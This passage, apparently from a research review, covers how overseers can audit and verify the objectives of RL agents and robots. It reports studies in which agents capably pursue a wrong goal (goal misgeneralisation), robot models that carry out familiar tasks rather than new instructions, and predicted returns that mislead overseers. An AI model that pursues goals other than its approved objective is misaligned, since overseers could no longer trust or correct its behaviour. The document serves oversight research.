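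Reward bars show the agent's learned predictions, which can differ from the reward function. They can therefore reveal faults that someone reading the code would miss, but they don't show whether the reward function or the agent's learning caused those faults.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Someone who audits a demonstration has to work out which objective it implies. The closest controlled evidence comes from studies in which people infer a robot's reward function from its demonstrations.

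*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a delivery robot that loses 3 points for going through mud and 1 point for every step. It goes around the mud if the detour adds two steps, but straight through if the detour adds four. A person who has seen only the short detour may well expect the robot to take the long one too.

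The analysis covered 212 of the 216 people recruited online. In each of three simple domains, participants learned which features mattered but not their weights. They watched five or seven demonstrations, then drew the path they expected the robot to take in each of six new environments. An answer counted as correct only if the path was optimal.

The researchers sorted the tests by difficulty in advance. A test was hard if the right path followed from few of the reward functions that a viewer might still believe in. Participants solved 86% of the easy tests, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. They were less confident on harder tests (correlation −0.36), so they had some sense of when they were likely to be wrong.

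Choosing demonstrations that contradicted what a viewer would probably expect raised accuracy on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83%. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. The best set of demonstrations may depend on whether an auditor is more concerned with routine behaviour or unusual cases.

An owner's recordings would probably be harder to interpret. In this study, the robot always behaved optimally, the researchers selected informative runs, and participants knew the relevant features from the start. The coffee-carrying study showed that recordings made by guiding a robot by hand have none of these advantages.

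No group in this study saw the reward weights directly, so the study doesn't show whether demonstrations work better or worse than the weights themselves. The two may work best together. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sukkerd and colleagues, which suggests that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany a numerical reward function.

### Forms that people have not tried to read

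No participants in these studies saw a task vector or a reward decoded from one, and no study compared all four forms. Rani and colleagues tested goals that were lists of facts, so their results don't apply to goals given as photographs, which omit different information.

The scores for the other forms aren't directly comparable either, because the tests differ in how easy they are to pass by guessing:

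| Form | What people had to do | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Choose the better of two | 65% | 50% |
| Reward function | Choose one of three videos | 91% | 33% |
| Goal as a list of facts | Choose one of three videos | 93% | 33% |
| Demonstrations | Draw the robot's path in a new place | 40% to 86% | Much lower |
| Goal image | No test | – | – |
| Task vector | No test | – | – |

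Only the two rows with three videos support a direct comparison, and they show no clear difference between goals and rewards.

Some of the findings about rewards probably apply to task vectors, because decoding a vector produces a reward function. If people struggle as the number of features grows, they are unlikely to cope with the 50 or more unnamed, learned features that many agents use. A map of the decoded rewards shows the reward for each place instead of the features, and this kind of information helped people in Sanneman and Shah's experiments. But a decoded reward can be wrong in many places without changing the behaviour, as on the ring with twelve positions, so readers might raise more false alarms than they would with code.

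A fair comparison would put the same mistake into all four forms. Researchers could leave the wet floor out of the warehouse owner's code, photograph, recording and decoded map, tell participants what the owner wants, and count how many notice the omission. They would also need to include correct objectives, since a participant who rejects everything would catch every mistake.

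## Will the agent pursue the objective that was audited?

The warehouse robot can cross the wet floor even if the owner's reward code is correct and someone has checked it. How easily this can happen depends partly on whether the agent uses its objective to calculate what to do or has only learned to respond to it.

### Planners and trained policies

A planner uses the objective every time it chooses an action. In the warehouse, it would predict the places on each route, apply the reward code to them and add up the discounted rewards. As before, the aisle earns 8.1 and the wet floor earns 7.2, so the planner chooses the aisle. If the owner moves the −1 penalty from the wet floor to the aisle, the totals swap and the robot crosses the wet floor.

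A trained policy does not make this calculation. Training adjusted its actions to suit the training objectives, but nothing guarantees that those actions will change correctly when the objective changes.

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a planner with five kinds of trained policy in simulated navigation tasks. Like the goal-image planners described earlier, their planner minimizes the distance to the encoded goal. To make the agent avoid a place instead of going there, they flipped the sign of this distance and left the networks unchanged. When they trained the agents in some mazes and tested them in others, only the planner solved the new mazes.

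Planners are not always more reliable than trained policies. In a two-room environment with good training data, the planner reached 79.6% of its goals, while the trained policies reached between 86% and 100%. A planner's predictions can be wrong, its search can miss a good plan, and its cost function can be misleading, as with the goal images. But an auditor can inspect the predicted states and their costs separately, which is much harder with a policy that outputs only an action.

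### Capable pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One of their agents ignored a coin when they moved it, although an auditor would have found no fault in the agent's reward.

During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall or to move right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went through it every time it got there, 114 times in all. But the critic's predicted returns were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. An overseer who inferred the agent's goal from those predictions would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

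A success rate can make this problem look like partial success, because an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent could find them anywhere.

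It is harder to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, and these agents relied more on shape. Their preferences were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would reach more often in about 90% of new pairs.

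Brown and Young trained 96 of these agents on one goal and then on a second. The agents continued to value features of the first goal, even those the second goal lacked. So if an owner corrects the reward code and continues training the same agent, the agent may keep part of the old objective even though it no longer appears in the code.

### Robots that carry out a different instruction

The coin and maze agents got their goals from training. Several studies from 2026 instead tested robots that are given their objective as a written instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) put three robot-control models in familiar simulated scenes and gave them either the usual instruction, no instruction, or a new one that was feasible in the scene.

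| Model | Usual instruction: success | No instruction: success at the usual task | New instruction: does the new task | New instruction: does the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

In the standard test, all three appear to follow instructions almost perfectly. But many scenes had been paired with only one task in training, so a robot could often guess the task from the scene. *LangForce* (2026) reports a similar result on 24 simulated tasks, where another model succeeded 47.8% of the time when trained with instructions and 44.6% when trained without them.

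Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, so the robots may have failed partly because they lacked skill. To check this, Fang and colleagues removed the object used in the old task from one group of scenes. Average success at the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%, which means the robots had been capable of many tasks they didn't do.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, examined what π0.5 does after a change to the instruction or the scene. In 69% of 381 runs, it carried out a familiar behaviour from training. It followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27%, and made no coherent movement in the other 4%. Excluding changes that left the old behaviour valid, the share of familiar behaviour rose to 87%.

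Fang and colleagues blame the robots' reliance on the scene, but Chen and colleagues found that the robot did react to instructions. A new instruction often made it perform a different task from training, though not the one requested. The robot also used its camera. In nine runs, the researchers swapped two objects and then moved them, and each time the robot reached accurately for the wrong object in its new position.

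Chen and colleagues used a remedy similar to placing the coins randomly. They trained robots on scenes in which the same instruction requires different movements. With 400 demonstrations for each version, a real robot arm succeeded with objects in new positions in 35 of 40 attempts, up from 3 of 40. Fang and colleagues left the models unchanged. They compared the action each model produced when given an instruction with the action it produced without one, then exaggerated the difference. π0.5 then did the new task in 21.7% of runs, but it still did the old one in 36.2%.

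### How zero-shot agents fall short

A zero-shot agent practises on many objectives, so it is less likely to form a single habit. In theory, an exact forward-backward (FB) agent follows the best policy for any reward function, but the proof assumes that the agent always takes the action with the highest predicted return. Touati and colleagues explain that a computer can't find that action exactly when actions are continuous (the angle of a joint, for example), so they train a policy network to approximate it.

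Poor training data causes larger errors. If no recording shows what happens after an action, training can't correct a prediction that the action is excellent, and the policy learns to choose it. Jeen showed this in a maze by deleting every leftward movement from the recordings. The remaining data still contained enough information to reach two goals, but the FB agent reached neither. A "conservative" version, which lowers the predicted return of actions missing from the data, reached both.

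Jeen also trained agents on samples of 100,000 recorded steps from larger datasets. The conservative version scored 148 on average and ordinary FB scored 99. With the full datasets, the scores were 267 and 256, so the conservative version helps mainly when data are scarce. On a second benchmark, whose recordings came from narrower behaviour, ordinary FB reached 10% of the score of an agent trained for the single task. The conservative version did almost seven times better than ordinary FB but still scored below the single-task agent.

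An overseer cannot detect this from the agent's own predictions. In one maze, FB's predicted returns rose as the data became scarcer and worse, although the resulting policies earned little, so an overseer who relied on those predictions would have been most confident in the worst agents.

An agent also can't act on information it can't observe. Jeen gave three simulated bodies faulty sensors, which either added noise or went blank 20% of the time. In five of the six combinations of body and fault, FB earned less than half of what it earned with perfect sensors. Adding a memory of the last 32 steps helped, bringing the four-legged body close to its score with perfect sensors.

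Sensor faults can give an FB agent the wrong task vector by adding noise to the encoder's input. If they affect only the policy's input, the task vector is right but the policy acts on inaccurate readings of the agent's state. Jeen separated these cases by adding noise to one input at a time, and an auditor with access to the networks could do the same.

The agent is also less reliable when the objective is unfamiliar. Jeen notes that the policy should be nearly optimal for a new task vector only if the vector falls within the training distribution. Results from the conservative method offer some indirect evidence of this. The method scored 148 when its correction covered randomly drawn vectors, but only 108 when it covered just the vectors of goal states in the recordings.

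An agent can behave poorly even when it has the necessary skill. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) kept four kinds of zero-shot agent unchanged and searched for better task vectors by trying them out. Performance improved by 10% to 40% within a few tens of runs. Like the adjusted vectors of Tu and colleagues, the better vectors may decode to rewards that look less like the owner's.

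### Changing one part of the objective

An overseer can test whether an agent uses its objective by changing one part of the objective in a way that calls for different behaviour, predicting that behaviour, and checking whether it occurs. Suppose the warehouse robot has learned a habit of going to the shelf, taking the aisle if it is open and crossing the wet floor if it isn't.

| Change | What the objective implies | What the habit produces |
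|---|---|---|
| None | Aisle (8.1 against 7.2) | Aisle |
| All rewards multiplied by ten | Aisle | Aisle |
| Penalty moved from the wet floor to the aisle | Wet floor (8.1 against 7.2) | Aisle |
| Aisle blocked | Wet floor (7.2 against 0 for waiting) | Wet floor |
| Aisle blocked and penalty raised to −10 | Wait at the dock (0 against −0.9) | Wet floor |

Only the third and fifth tests can expose the habit, so a robot could pass hundreds of tests like the others without using the objective.

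*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls situations that separate the true goal from a likely substitute "distinguishing levels", and it also scores the agent on the substitute. For a mouse that trained with cheese in the corner, it measures how often the mouse reaches the corner after the cheese has moved. A mouse that reaches the corner but misses the cheese can get around the maze but has the wrong goal, while one that reaches neither may be unable to get around the maze.

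Running the agent with no objective, as Fang and colleagues did, also helps by showing what it does by default. For an agent that takes a task vector, the auditor should first decode the new vector, because a change the encoder drops can't affect the policy.

### What a short test can guarantee

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) study how few questions it takes to establish that a robot shares a person's objective. They call a robot aligned if every policy that is best under the robot's reward function is also best under the person's, so the two functions don't have to be equal.

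The first test is for a robot that always acts optimally on its own reward function, and it assumes that this function and the person's are weighted sums of the same known features. For each state, the tester calculates the discounted feature totals that follow the person's best action and each worse one. The robot's weights must favour the best action in every comparison.

In the warehouse with the aisle open, let the robot's reward be a for the shelf and b for the wet floor. From the dock, taking the aisle earns 8.1a and crossing the wet floor earns 8.1a + 0.9b, so the aisle is better only if b is negative. Waiting one step before taking the aisle earns 7.29a, so going at once is better only if a is positive. The remaining comparisons add no further conditions. A tester who can read the robot's two weights therefore only has to check that a is positive and b is negative. A robot with a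 = 3 and b = −0.2 passes, and one with a = 1 and b = 0 fails.

The result holds only for this layout. A robot with rewards of +1 and −10 also passes, but it waits at the dock if a pallet blocks the aisle, whereas the owner's rewards of +1 and −1 favour crossing. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments are enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and the same intended reward. But the tester would have to be able to build any environment and see the robot's complete policy in it, which isn't realistic for a warehouse.

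A tester who can't read the weights can work them out from the robot's rewards for enough individual states. The robot's preferences between pairs of runs can also be enough. In one small grid world, two such pairs were enough for a proof.

All these guarantees assume that the robot acts optimally on its reward function, which a trained policy may not do. A robot that receives the right code but follows a habit would pass the check on its weights and could still cross the wet floor. For agents that use successor features, the task vector is a list of such weights, so an auditor could apply the check to it if the owner's reward can be expressed in those features. Passing would show that the vector is right, but not that the policy follows it.

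A tester who can see only what the robot does can't prove with certainty that it is aligned. The robot may choose partly at random, so one correct action in a state doesn't show that it will act the same way next time. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which states to test. The most accurate picked states along a few informative runs and was almost always right. A shorter test let more misaligned robots pass.

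They also used a simulated driving task to try the harder case in which the person can't write down a reward function and only chooses between runs. With simulated choices, the best tests were 100% accurate. A small pilot with real people's choices produced a test that was 72% accurate.

### Is a readable objective still useful?

Auditing an objective is less useful if the agent may not pursue it. Langosco and colleagues stress that training an agent on a reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that reward, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that an agent may fail to pursue even a perfectly specified goal. Neither discusses audits, but it follows that approving the objective isn't enough to justify trusting the agent. The results for robots given written instructions are stronger evidence for this, since an overseer could have approved every new instruction given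 to OpenVLA-OFT and the robot would still have carried out only 0.4% of them.

A readable objective helps an auditor locate the fault when an agent misbehaves. Langosco and colleagues observe that the unwanted behaviour scores highly on the reward if the reward is wrong, but poorly if the agent has learned the wrong goal. For a zero-shot agent, the auditor can also score the same run on the decoded reward. Sikchi and colleagues use the fact that the return under the original reward equals the return under the decoded reward plus the return under the part of the reward that the encoding dropped.

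Suppose the robot crosses the wet floor while the aisle is open:

| Where the fault lies | Is crossing optimal under the code? | Is it optimal under the decoded reward? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner left out the penalty | Yes, tied with the aisle | Yes, tied with the aisle |
| The encoding lost the penalty | No | Yes |
| The policy doesn't follow a correct vector | No | No |

With the two-label vector from the warehouse example, crossing earns 8.1 under the decoded reward, the most any route can earn. It earns 7.2 under the reward code, because the encoding dropped rewards worth −0.9 on this route. The owner should therefore fix the vector before retraining the policy.

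This method works only if the auditor knows the best possible return, which is easy to calculate for four places but usually requires training a comparison agent for a humanoid. The auditor also can't tell from a low score whether the agent has the wrong goal or lacks skill, so they still need tests like the one with the mouse and the corner.

The evidence that agents ignore their objectives is a reason to test whether they follow them, but overseers should still read the objectives. Fang and colleagues had to know what a robot had been told to do in order to count the runs in which it did the wrong task. If an agent will act on an approved objective immediately, the overseer should first run these tests in simulation, including some in which the agent's usual behaviour would be wrong.
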